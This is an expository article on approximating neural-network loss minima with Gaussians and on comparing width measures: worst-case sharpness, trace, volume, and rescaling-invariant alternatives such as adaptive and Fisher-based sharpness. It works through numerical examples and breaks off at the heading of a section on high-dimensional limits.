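# Gaussian approximations of neural-network loss minima, and the narrowest direction as a measure of width

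## How a minimum is approximated by a Gaussian, and which eigenvalue measures its width

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. When training ends near a minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, the width of the minimum is how far the weights can move in each direction before the loss rises noticeably. Researchers usually estimate this width by approximating the loss near the minimum with a quadratic bowl. The bowl corresponds to a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to as many dimensions as there are weights, and the Gaussian's spread in each direction measures the bowl's width in that direction.

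### Weights, loss and curvature

*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard set-up. There are n training examples, each an input paired with the correct output. A non-negative penalty measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and the loss L(w) is the average penalty over the n examples, where w is the list of all the network's weights. If there are d weights, w is a point in d-dimensional space, and L gives every point a height, which is why people speak of a loss landscape.

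The gradient is the list of d slopes of this landscape, one per weight. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes a step against the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. A point where all the slopes are zero can be the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill or a mountain pass, and we need the second derivatives to tell which.

The Hessian, H, is the d-by-d matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. For example, the loss ½(5a² + 8ab + 5b²), with weights a and b, has a Hessian with 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two. The curvature is 5 if a moves alone, 9 if a and b move together by equal amounts, and 1 if they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. The last two directions are perpendicular, and in coordinates along them the loss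 has no cross term, so it is the sum of two separate parabolas. These directions are the eigenvectors of H, and their curvatures, 9 and 1, are its eigenvalues.

Every Hessian is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. The curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. For example, the curvature when only a changes is 5, the average of 9 and 1. So no direction has higher curvature than the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

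At a point where the gradient is zero, the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues show what kind of point it is. If all are positive, it is a local minimum, and if some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle. If none are negative but some are exactly zero, the signs don't settle whether the point is a minimum, because the loss in those directions may rise slowly through higher-order terms or not rise at all. This matters for neural networks because Sagun and colleagues found that most eigenvalues are close to zero at the end of training.

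### From the loss to a bowl, and from the bowl to a Gaussian

Let w* be a minimum and L* the loss there. Pick a direction v of unit length and walk a distance t along it. The loss along the walk is an ordinary function of one variable, so Taylor's theorem expands it into its value at the start, plus the slope times t, plus half the second derivative times t², plus terms in t³ and higher. The slope is zero because w* is a minimum. The second derivative is the curvature in the direction v, which in matrix notation is vᵀHv. Dropping the higher terms leaves

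L(w* + tv) ≈ L* + ½ t² vᵀHv.

The formula is simplest in coordinates that run along the eigenvectors. Write x₁, …, x_d for the displacements from w* along them and λ₁, …, λ_d for the eigenvalues:

L(w) ≈ L* + ½ (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λ_d x_d²).

To get a Gaussian, assign each setting of the weights a probability density that falls off as its loss rises:

p(w) ∝ exp(−(L(w) − L*)/T).

The number T is a temperature, a name from statistical physics, and it fixes how large a rise in loss counts as large. At a low T the density concentrates tightly around the minimum, while a high T lets it spread. Put the quadratic form into the exponent, and the exponential of a sum becomes a product with one factor, exp(−λᵢxᵢ²/2T), for each eigenvector. A one-dimensional Gaussian with variance s² has density proportional to exp(−x²/2s²). Comparing the two gives s² = T/λᵢ. The density is therefore a Gaussian centred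 on w*, and its covariance matrix, which records the spread in all directions at once, is T times the inverse of the Hessian:

Σ = T H⁻¹, with eigenvalues T/λ₁, …, T/λ_d.

So far nothing random has happened to the network. The Gaussian is the bowl in another notation, with T as the exchange rate.

Bayesian statistics gives T a definite value. Its aim here is to find the posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the data. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Probabilities of independent examples multiply, so the losses add, and the total over n examples is n times the average loss L(w). The probability of the data is then exp(−nL(w)), which is the density above with T = 1/n. Edeling and Coveney (2026) derive this in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification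 via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*. They also cover regression, where the network predicts a quantity and the loss is half the squared error. In that case T is σ²/n if the measurements have noise of variance σ².

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation, a name with two meanings that Katsevich (2024) separates in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*. In analysis, it refers to an approximate value for the integral of a function such as exp(−nL), a theory that goes back to Laplace in 1774. In Bayesian statistics, it usually refers to the Gaussian itself, centred on the minimum with covariance (nH)⁻¹. Both meanings rest on the same expansion, which gives the integral, up to constants, as exp(−nL*) divided by the square root of the determinant of H, the product of its eigenvalues. MacKay (1992) brought the method to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework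 for Backpropagation Networks*, using it to put error bars on weights and outputs and to compare models by their evidence, which is the integral just described.

Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that the Gaussian form comes from cutting off the expansion at the quadratic term, and that the true posterior of a network may have several peaks and look nothing like a Gaussian. They also treat the weights at which training stopped as the exact minimum, a common practice that assumes the slope term is zero. Because the Hessian of a trained network can have negative eigenvalues, which would make the variance T/λ negative, they use the Gauss–Newton matrix instead. This is the part of the Hessian that remains after linearizing the network in its weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

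### The basin, and an example with three directions

Width can also be defined without any probabilities. Choose a tolerance ε and ask which weights near w* keep the loss within ε of the minimum. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, work with a close relative, the loss sublevel set, which contains every setting of the weights, near or far, whose loss lies at or below a chosen level. The basin is the piece of such a set around one minimum. Under the quadratic approximation it consists of the points with ½(λ₁x₁² + … + λ_d x_d²) ≤ ε. Dividing by ε turns this into

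x₁²/(2ε/λ₁) + … + x_d²/(2ε/λ_d) ≤ 1,

the equation of a solid ellipsoid. Its axes run along the eigenvectors of H, and the half-axis along the i-th one has length √(2ε/λᵢ). One can check this directly, since walking that far along the eigenvector raises the loss by ½ · λᵢ · 2ε/λᵢ = ε.

Suppose a network has three weights and a Hessian with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. The tolerance is ε = 0.005 and the temperature is T = 0.01, the value a Bayesian would use for a classifier with 100 training examples.

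| Direction | Hessian eigenvalue λ | Half-axis of the basin, √(2ε/λ) | Covariance eigenvalue, T/λ | Standard deviation, √(T/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Widest | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The half-axes equal the standard deviations because T = 2ε. For other values of T, the two columns would differ by a common factor, but the ellipsoid's proportions would stay the same. The curvatures span a factor of 10,000 but the widths span only 100, because width is proportional to the inverse square root of curvature. A move of 0.1 along the widest direction raises the loss by 0.00005. The same move raises it by 0.005 along the middle direction, which is exactly the tolerance, and by 0.5 along the narrowest, which is a hundred times the tolerance.

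In three dimensions, the ellipsoid contains only about a fifth of the Gaussian's probability, even though its half-axes equal the standard deviations. Each direction adds T/2 to the average rise in loss, whatever its curvature, because steeper directions have correspondingly smaller spread. A draw from the example's Gaussian therefore has a loss about 0.015 above the minimum on average, three times the tolerance, and the gap grows with each added weight.

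The idea that width matters for networks owes much to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which does not use a Gaussian. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and measures the region with a box whose edges are parallel to the weight axes. Half the length of an edge gives the precision needed in that weight to keep the network's outputs nearly the same. Weights in a wide box therefore take fewer bits to describe; specifying a weight to within 0.01 rather than 1 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, more bits. The box's volume depends on the product of all the precisions, so it measures overall size rather than the narrowest direction. The box also limits changes in output, whereas the ellipsoid limits changes in loss.

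### Smallest or largest eigenvalue

Two matrices describe the same bowl, the Hessian H and the covariance TH⁻¹, and they share their eigenvectors. Their eigenvalues are reciprocals of each other up to the factor T, and taking reciprocals reverses the order. In the example the largest Hessian eigenvalue, 100, and the smallest covariance eigenvalue, 0.0001, both belong to the narrowest direction. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue, 0.01, belongs to the widest one. In general

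smallest covariance eigenvalue = T / (largest Hessian eigenvalue).

The smallest eigenvalue therefore measures a minimum's width only if it is taken from the covariance. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the loss rises least, and in a real network that direction is often so flat that the eigenvalue is indistinguishable from zero. Much of the literature instead uses sharpness, which usually means the largest Hessian eigenvalue. At a fixed T, the greater the sharpness, the smaller the smallest covariance eigenvalue.

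The curvature in any direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it never exceeds the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is the curvature in the narrowest direction. The weights can therefore move a distance √(2ε/λ_max) from the minimum in any direction without raising the loss by more than ε. In the example, this distance is 0.01. It is the radius of the largest ball around w* that fits inside the ellipsoid, and it would not change if the other two eigenvalues were a thousand times smaller. This makes it a worst-case width, unlike measures that average over directions or combine the widths in all directions into a volume.

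The covariance eigenvalue is a variance, so the width in units of the weights is its square root. It also depends on the temperature T. Going from 50 training examples to 1,000 at the same average loss divides every Bayesian variance by 20, although the shape of the minimum is unchanged. Edeling and Coveney regard this contraction as a practical nuisance. In one regression problem with 50 examples, they had to keep 31 directions under the standard scaling before their 90 percent intervals covered 90 percent of held-out data, but only two with a temperature that omits the factor 1/n. Comparing the smallest covariance eigenvalues of two networks is informative about their minima only if both use the same T.

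A Bayesian prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing data, also changes the covariance. For a Gaussian prior with variance σ₀², the variance along the i-th eigenvector becomes 1/(λᵢ/T + 1/σ₀²). With σ₀² = 1, the narrowest variance in the example falls from 1/10,000 to 1/10,001, and the widest falls from 1 to ½. A direction with λ = 0, which had no finite variance without the prior, gets the prior's variance of 1. The prior can therefore mostly determine the largest covariance eigenvalues, but the smallest depends mainly on the loss.

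### Other Gaussians around a minimum

The covariance TH⁻¹ follows from the shape of the loss alone. Two other Gaussians also occur around trained networks, and their narrow directions may differ from those of the loss.

One is the cloud of weights that training itself visits. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples, so the steps are noisy, and with a constant learning rate the weights end up jittering around a minimum without coming to rest. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the cloud's shape under four assumptions: the gradient noise is Gaussian, its covariance C is constant near the minimum, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss there is a quadratic bowl with positive curvature throughout. The weights then settle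 into a Gaussian whose covariance Σ, the stationary covariance, satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/S) C,

where η is the learning rate and S the number of examples in a minibatch. If C has the same eigenvectors as H, with eigenvalues c₁, …, c_d, the variance along the i-th eigenvector is ηcᵢ/(2Sλᵢ). The curvature is still in the denominator, but the noise is now in the numerator.

The shape of the cloud depends on how the noise is distributed over directions. If the noise is equally strong in all of them, the cloud has covariance proportional to H⁻¹, as for the Gaussian implied by the loss, with ηc/(2S) in place of T. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) illustrates this case on a quadratic loss, where SGD with equal noise in all directions converges to the correct Gaussian, and warns that unequal noise generally leads to a different distribution from the posterior. Real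 gradient noise is unequal and tends to be strongest in the directions of largest curvature. If cᵢ is proportional to λᵢ, the curvature cancels, and the cloud in the three-direction example would be round even though the basin is a hundred times longer than it is wide.

The newest analysis, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026), predicts a cloud of weights that matches the shape of the loss even less closely. It keeps the steps discrete and assumes, based on experiments, that the noise is roughly proportional to curvature. Its formula gives a bounded variance in sharp directions. At a learning rate of 0.005, the variance in the example's steepest direction would be about a third larger than in the middle one, leaving aside random variation in the curvature between minibatches. The narrower of these two directions in the loss would therefore be the wider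 one in the cloud. In nearly flat directions, the variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, and there is no stationary distribution. Even the widest direction of the example's loss, which is not quite flat, would need about 10,000 steps at that learning rate to reach 63 percent of its final variance. Ignashin and colleagues also point out that Gaussian noise in the minibatches need not produce a Gaussian cloud of weights.

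The remaining Gaussian is one that an experimenter adds on purpose. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took finished language models such as Llama-3.1-8B, drew a random vector from a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, added increasing multiples of it to the weights, and recorded how test scores changed. The covariance of this noise is a multiple of the identity matrix and contains no information about the loss, so any information comes from how the scores change. The noise is also a poor probe of the narrowest direction, because in a model with eight billion weights, the component of a random vector along any one fixed direction is typically about 1/90,000 of the vector's length. The noise can therefore be large overall and still hardly move the weights along that direction. To address this, Chen and colleagues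 searched separately for the most damaging direction, using perturbations the same size as the random noise.

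## Worst-case, average and volume measures of width compared

The worst-case width depends only on the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The average and volume measures combine all the eigenvalues, so they can rank two minima in the opposite order. If the loss is exactly quadratic, each measure has a short formula, and comparing the formulas explains why the rankings can differ.

### Four formulas for the same bowl

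Suppose all d eigenvalues are positive, and let x₁, …, x_d again be the displacements from the minimum along the eigenvectors.

A displacement of length ρ does the most harm along the narrowest direction, where it raises the loss by

½ρ²λ_max.

Setting this equal to the tolerance ε gives back the worst-case width, √(2ε/λ_max).

For the average case, add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight. Such noise has the same distribution in any set of perpendicular coordinates, so each xᵢ² has mean σ² along the eigenvectors too, and the mean rise in loss is

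½σ²(λ₁ + … + λ_d) = ½σ² tr(H).

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries and equals the sum of its eigenvalues. When d is large, the noise vector has length close to σ√d, so noise of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² tr(H)/d. This is the worst-case formula with the largest curvature replaced by the mean curvature, tr(H)/d.

The volume of the basin follows from its half-axes. An ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1 stretched by a factor √(2ε/λᵢ) along each eigenvector, and each stretch multiplies the volume. If C_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions,

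volume = C_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √det(H).

A ball with this volume has radius √(2ε/g), where g = det(H)^(1/d) is the geometric mean of the curvatures. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) defines a minimum's entropy as minus half the mean logarithm of the eigenvalues of H, which equals the logarithm of this radius up to an additive constant.

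Larsen and colleagues use yet another measure, the Gaussian width. Pick a random direction and squeeze the basin between two parallel planes perpendicular to it. The Gaussian width is half the distance between the planes, averaged over directions and multiplied by roughly √d. A ball of radius r has a Gaussian width of about r√d. For the ellipsoid, the square of the Gaussian width is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared half-axes:

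(2ε/λ₁) + … + (2ε/λ_d) = 2ε tr(H⁻¹).

A ball with the same Gaussian width has a radius of about √(2ε/h), where h is the harmonic mean of the curvatures.

All four measures have the form √(2ε/m), where m is a different summary of the curvatures in each. For positive curvatures, the largest is at least the arithmetic mean, which is at least the geometric mean, which is at least the harmonic mean. The worst-case radius, which uses the largest curvature, is therefore never larger than the other three, and all four are equal only if the bowl is perfectly round.

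### Two minima with a million weights

Consider two minima, each with a million weights. At minimum A one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 999,999 are 0.01. At minimum B all the eigenvalues are 10. With the tolerance ε = 0.005 from the three-weight example, the radii are:

| Measure | Curvature that sets it | Radius for A | Radius for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | largest, λ_max | 0.010 | 0.032 |
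| Average over noise | arithmetic mean, tr(H)/d | 0.995 | 0.032 |
| Volume | geometric mean, det(H)^(1/d) | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Gaussian width | harmonic mean, d/tr(H⁻¹) | 1.000 | 0.032 |

Along their narrowest directions, B is about three times wider than A, but by the average and volume measures A is about thirty times wider than B. The Hessian traces are 10,100 for A and 10 million for B, so noise of the same variance raises the loss about 990 times as much at B as at A. The steep direction accounts for 100 of A's 10,100.

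The volumes differ far more. A's basin is longer than B's by a factor of √1000, or about 32, in each of the 999,999 shallow directions, and shorter by a factor of √10 in the steep one. Its volume is therefore larger by a factor of 10^1,499,998, or about e^(3.45 million). If the steep eigenvalue had been 0.01 like the others, this factor would have been 10^1,500,000, so the steep direction reduces the volume by a factor of just 100. In the description-length terms of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, specifying a point to the required precision takes about five million fewer bits in A's basin than in B's, or five fewer per weight.

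With a million parameters, volume is also sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalues. Overestimating every eigenvalue by one percent changes the trace by one percent and the worst-case radius by half a percent, but it changes the volume by a factor of about e^5,000.

The Gaussian width is the least familiar of the four measures, and its use is easiest to see in the problem Larsen and colleagues set out to solve. They start from a point at distance R from the minimum, restrict training to a random k-dimensional subspace through that point, and ask whether this subspace meets the basin. It probably does once k plus a quantity they call the local angular dimension exceeds d. For a quadratic bowl with half-axes rᵢ, they estimate this quantity from below as the sum of rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²). Each half-axis adds almost one to the sum if it is much longer than R and almost nothing if it is much shorter.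 At R = 10, the sum is about 9,900 for A and 10 for B, and A's steep direction reduces its sum by less than one. In a simulated bowl where half the axes were long and half were short, random subspaces began to reach low loss when their dimension was about half the full dimension.

### For and against the narrowest direction

The argument for λ_max is that it alone gives an exact bound on how far the weights can safely move in any direction. The determinant of H and the trace of H⁻¹ give no bound, because flat directions can offset a steep one. Curvatures of 1 and 1 have the same product as curvatures of 10,000 and 0.0001, but the distance that is safe in every direction is a hundred times shorter in the second case. The trace of H does give a bound, since no eigenvalue exceeds the sum when none is negative, but it can be very loose. For B it guarantees a distance of only 0.00003, a thousand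 times less than the true 0.032.

The worst-case guarantee is useful when the direction of the displacement is not random. Near a minimum the gradient is Hx, so the component of the displacement x along each eigenvector is multiplied by the curvature in that direction. If the weights move away from A by the same small amount along every eigenvector, the displacement is almost perpendicular to the steep direction, but the gradient lies within six degrees of it. Any procedure that follows gradients uphill will therefore find the narrowest direction, even if it starts with almost no component along it.

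One objection to λ_max is that A's other 999,999 eigenvalues have no effect on it. If they were all replaced by 100, the worst-case width would still be 0.01, but the volume would shrink by a factor of 10^1,999,998. Random noise of a given length raises the loss at A about 1/9,900 as much as the worst displacement of that length, so the worst case is very pessimistic when the perturbations of interest are random, as with noisy hardware. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) point out in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that the generalization guarantee behind sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that penalizes the loss a short step uphill, rests on the average over directions. The worst case is only an upper bound on that average, so it gives a looser guarantee.

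The choice of measure can also change where training ends up. Wen and colleagues built a loss with four weights, F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², where F₁ and F₂ are functions of x₁ and x₂ and F₁ > F₂ > 0. Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 is a minimum, and its two non-zero curvatures are proportional to F₁ and F₂. Sharpness-aware minimization with all the data at once moved along this plane of minima to the point where F₁, and so the largest eigenvalue, is smallest. With one example at a time, it moved to the point where F₁ + F₂, and so the trace, is smallest. Gradient descent on a third version of the penalty, which measures the loss one step along the gradient, moved to the point where F₂ is smallest. That version favours a minimum with one very small non-zero curvature, even if the other is large.

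### The smallest eigenvalue and infinite volumes

If the smallest Hessian eigenvalue, λ_min, is negative, the point is not a minimum. If it is positive, the ellipsoid's longest half-axis is √(2ε/λ_min), which is 1 for A and 0.032 for B. This is the farthest the weights can move from the minimum in any direction without leaving the ellipsoid.

As λ_min falls towards zero, the longest half-axis grows without limit, and so does the volume. For example, the loss x₁² + x₂², as a function of three weights, does not depend on x₃, so its basin is an infinitely long cylinder. In other cases the basin is finite and only its approximation is infinite. If the loss also contained a term x₃⁴, the Hessian at the minimum would be the same, but the basin would end at |x₃| = ε^(1/4), about 0.27 for ε = 0.005. For such losses the volume no longer shrinks as ε^(d/2), and the learning coefficient replaces d/2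 in the exponent.

Some researchers avoid the infinity by leaving out the small eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues assume that no eigenvalue is zero, acknowledge that this fails for networks with more weights than data, and keep only the large positive eigenvalues in their experiments. *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes an index that sums the base-ten logarithms of the k largest eigenvalues, where a smaller total means a wider basin. The ranking depends on k. With k = 1 the index is 2 for A and 1 for B, so B is wider, as in the worst case. With k = 2 it is 0 for A and 2 for B, so A is wider. Leaving out directions also means comparing volumes in different numbers of dimensions, such as an area with a length. Wu and colleagues note that the index depends only on the Hessian at one point,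 and that the loss may be smooth and convex only in a very small region around it. They often got inconsistent results from the index, and turned to a measure of how much the loss fluctuates along random lines through the minimum.

A better-motivated repair adds a constant c to every eigenvalue:

volume ≈ C_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √det(H + cI),

where I is the identity matrix. Part of c may already belong to the loss. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, amounts to adding a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector, and this raises every curvature by the same amount. The rest comes from the fact that volume a long way from the origin hardly matters if training never gets there. Weighting the volume by a Gaussian of variance σ₀², such as the distribution from which the initial weights come, has the same effect on the widths as the Bayesian prior in the previous section. It adds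 T/σ₀² to each eigenvalue.

The repair makes the volume finite, but the result depends on the choice of c. For A and B, c = 0.01 reduces the ratio of volumes from 10^1,499,998 to about 10^1,349,700, and c = 1 reduces it to about 10^518,500. It is also unclear which Gaussian to use, because the typical size of the weights may differ between the start and end of training and may be largest somewhere in between. The formula also leaves out the minimum's distance from the origin, which a full calculation with a Gaussian centred at the origin would include.

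Volume is also much harder to estimate than the trace. The curvature along a random direction is tr(H)/d on average, so a few random directions give a usable estimate of the trace. Estimating the determinant requires the whole distribution of eigenvalues. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate this distribution from products of H with random vectors, but the result is reliable only if c is well above the method's resolution near zero. This difference in difficulty helps explain why so many studies of flatness measure something close to the trace.

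The trace is a poor substitute for volume. Curvatures of 1 and 1 have the same trace as curvatures of 1.99 and 0.01, but the second basin has about seven times the area. Large eigenvalues dominate the trace because it is a sum, whereas volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues, so halving a tiny one matters as much as halving a large one. If volume is what matters, a better measure would be more sensitive to small eigenvalues than the trace is, but the largest eigenvalue is even less sensitive to them.

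### Rescaling the weights

All these measures, however they combine eigenvalues, share the weakness that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have very different widths. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

Their argument uses the rectifier, or ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input by a positive number α also multiplies the output by α. One can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next layer by α without changing the network's output for any input, although this moves the weights to a different point in the loss landscape.

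The smallest example has two weights. Let the network multiply its input by a and then by b, and train it on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and all these minima compute the same function. The Hessian there has b² and a² on the diagonal and 1 in the other two entries. Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, and the other equals the trace:

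sharpness = a² + b².

At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2, and at (10, 0.1) it is 100.01. With ε = 0.005, the worst-case width is 0.071 at the first point and 0.010 at the second. The width is smaller at (10, 0.1) because a multiplies any change in b by ten, so a change of 0.01 in b changes the product ab by 0.1.

Dinh and colleagues prove the general version. Rescaling multiplies the part of the Hessian that belongs to one layer by α², divides the part that belongs to the other layer by α², and leaves the mixed part unchanged. If the Hessian is not zero, some choice of α makes its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, and the trace grows with it. Counting the steep directions does not avoid the problem. In a network with several layers and a Hessian of rank r (r non-zero eigenvalues), rescaling can make at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large, where n is the number of weights in the smallest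 layer. With layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 10 weights and a rank of 500, it can make at least 490 directions arbitrarily steep.

Volume also fails, because it is infinite for every minimum. In the two-weight example, the basin consists of the points with ab between 0.9 and 1.1. The piece between a = 1 and a = 2 has an area of 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14. The piece between a = 2 and a = 4 is half as tall and twice as long, so it has the same area. Each further doubling of a adds the same area again, so the total is infinite. The proof for rectifier networks with one hidden layer is similar, and works by finding infinitely many copies of a small region along the valley or, if the two layers differ in size, copies that grow without limit.

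In this example, rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but can't reduce its sharpness below 2, the value when a and b are equal. The minimum that training reaches also depends on the starting weights. With very small steps, gradient descent on this loss keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with equal weights ends at (1, 1), and only a run that starts very unbalanced ends at (10, 0.1). The result of Dinh and colleagues therefore shows that sharpness alone doesn't determine how a network behaves, but it leaves open whether sharpness is informative about the networks that ordinary training produces.

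Dinh and colleagues also point out, more broadly, that curvature depends on the coordinates used to describe a network. For example, writing a weight w as 10u and training u turns the loss ½w² into 50u² and raises the curvature from 1 to 100, although the network is the same. Zhang and colleagues claim that their entropy is not subject to this criticism because it comes from a determinant, but with a single weight the determinant is the curvature, so it also changes by a factor of 100. The Bayesian integral as a whole stays the same, provided that the prior density changes along with the coordinates.

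### Measures that do not change under rescaling

The most direct reply is to measure each perturbation relative to the weight it changes. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) does this with adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss over all weight changes that form a vector of length at most ρ after each is divided by the size of its weight. In the example, if a changes by a fraction s and b by a fraction t, their product becomes (1 + s)(1 + t), which does not depend on a or b. For small changes the loss is about ½(s + t)², so its largest curvature is 2 at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

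Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, give general formulas for adaptive sharpness, using a matrix formed by multiplying the Hessian's entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. At a minimum and for small ρ, the worst-case adaptive sharpness is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, and the average-case version is ½ρ² times its trace. Adaptive sharpness therefore still requires a choice between worst case and average. The paper shows that the measure is invariant to the usual rescalings in residual networks and approximately invariant in vision transformers, where the smooth activation function scales only roughly like a rectifier.

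Adaptive sharpness still has several limitations. Kwon and colleagues designed it to handle the rescaling of individual units, and they point out that biases, the constants added to a unit's input, introduce a different redundancy and so must be left unnormalized. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that adaptive sharpness depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, enlarging the output weights drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any classifications. One proposed fix is to divide the outputs by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

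Adaptive sharpness has a further problem in transformers. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector through their dot product, which doesn't change when both vectors are rotated together. Suppose q = k = (1, 0) and the loss is ½(q·k − 1)². The adaptive sharpness is 2. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, so that all four weights are about 0.71, it falls to 1, although the function is the same. The ordinary sharpness is 2 in both cases, so here the adaptive correction introduces a dependence on the rotation. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that existing measures fail for transformers because attention has many more symmetries than older architectures.

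*Relative flatness* is closely related to the trace. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) divide one layer's Hessian into blocks, one for each pair of rows of the weight matrix, and add up the traces of the blocks, each weighted by the dot product of the two rows. For the layer with the single weight a, this is a² × b² = 1 at every minimum. The weighting arises because changing the weight matrix W to W + WA has the same effect as changing the layer's input φ to φ + Aφ. A minimum is therefore flat in this sense if small changes in the network's internal features increase the loss only slightly. The measure covers one layer at a time, and it needs a preprocessing step to be invariant to every rescaling of individual units. Because it averages over perturbations, it gives no worst-case guarantee.

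*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes an entropy of the normalized Hessian spectrum, so a factor common to all the eigenvalues cancels. Rescaling a layer multiplies that layer's own part of the Hessian by a single number, which the normalization removes, but according to the paper, non-linear changes of coordinates still alter the result. The normalization also removes absolute width, so a bowl with all its curvatures equal to 10 has the same normalized spectrum as a bowl with all of them equal to 0.01.

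A general way to handle changes of coordinates is to state explicitly how to measure length. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) does this with a metric, a matrix G that gives a small step δ squared length δᵀGδ. Ordinary sharpness implicitly takes G to be the identity. The paper replaces H with G⁻¹H, whose eigenvalues are curvatures per unit of squared length, and changes G whenever the coordinates change. If w = 10u, and the curvature and G are both 1 in w, they are both 100 in u, so their ratio stays 1. The determinant, trace and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H therefore don't depend on the coordinates.

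This solves the problem with u and w, but not the one with (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Those two points are in the same coordinates, and with G equal to the identity their sharpness is still 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work. They also allow any positive-definite matrix as G, so the width of a minimum depends on which metric is chosen.

One candidate metric is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that sharpness built on this matrix is unchanged by any smooth reparametrization that preserves the network's function, whereas the ordinary trace can become arbitrarily large or small. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that in networks with more weights than they need, the Fisher matrix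 has zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse and is not a valid metric. The usual fix is to add a small constant to its diagonal, but then it no longer measures the change in predictions.

The two-weight example also shows that a fully invariant measure can fail to distinguish between minima. If the measurement noise has variance 1, the Fisher matrix G at a minimum equals the Hessian H, so G⁻¹H is 1 at every minimum when the flat direction is left out. The same is true of any network that fits its training data exactly under squared error.

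Another approach treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as one point in a new space, called a quotient, and measures curvature only between different points. In the example, the valley ab = 1 becomes a single point, and the flat direction along it disappears. Da Silva and colleagues redefine sharpness this way for the symmetries of attention. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) studies an effective Hessian with the symmetry directions removed, and argues that even severe degeneracy in the ordinary Hessian may come entirely from symmetry. If so, some of the infinite volumes above are unrelated to how the network's function changes.

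The quotient requires a measure of length that is the same all along the valley. For rescaling, measuring changes relative to the weights works, as adaptive sharpness does, and it gives a curvature of 2 again. The quotient also requires a complete list of the symmetries, and it is easy to miss one. For example, a classifier usually ends with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total of the results, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows that this shift alone, applied by adding one vector to every row of the last weight matrix, can make a bound used to certify flatness grow without limit while the predictions stay the same. The paper fixes this by taking the smallest value of the bound over all such shifts.

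## Mathematical limits: many parameters and flat directions

The comparisons so far assumed that the loss near a minimum is exactly quadratic. Real losses are approximately quadratic only close to the minimum, and a Gaussian in many dimensions has almost none of its probability there. A quadratic can therefore match the height, slope and curvature of the loss at the minimum but be inaccurate at the weights where the Gaussian has most of its probability. The approximation also fails in directions where the curvature is zero, because the width there depends on higher-order terms that the Hessian does not contain.

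### How far from the minimum the Gaussian lies

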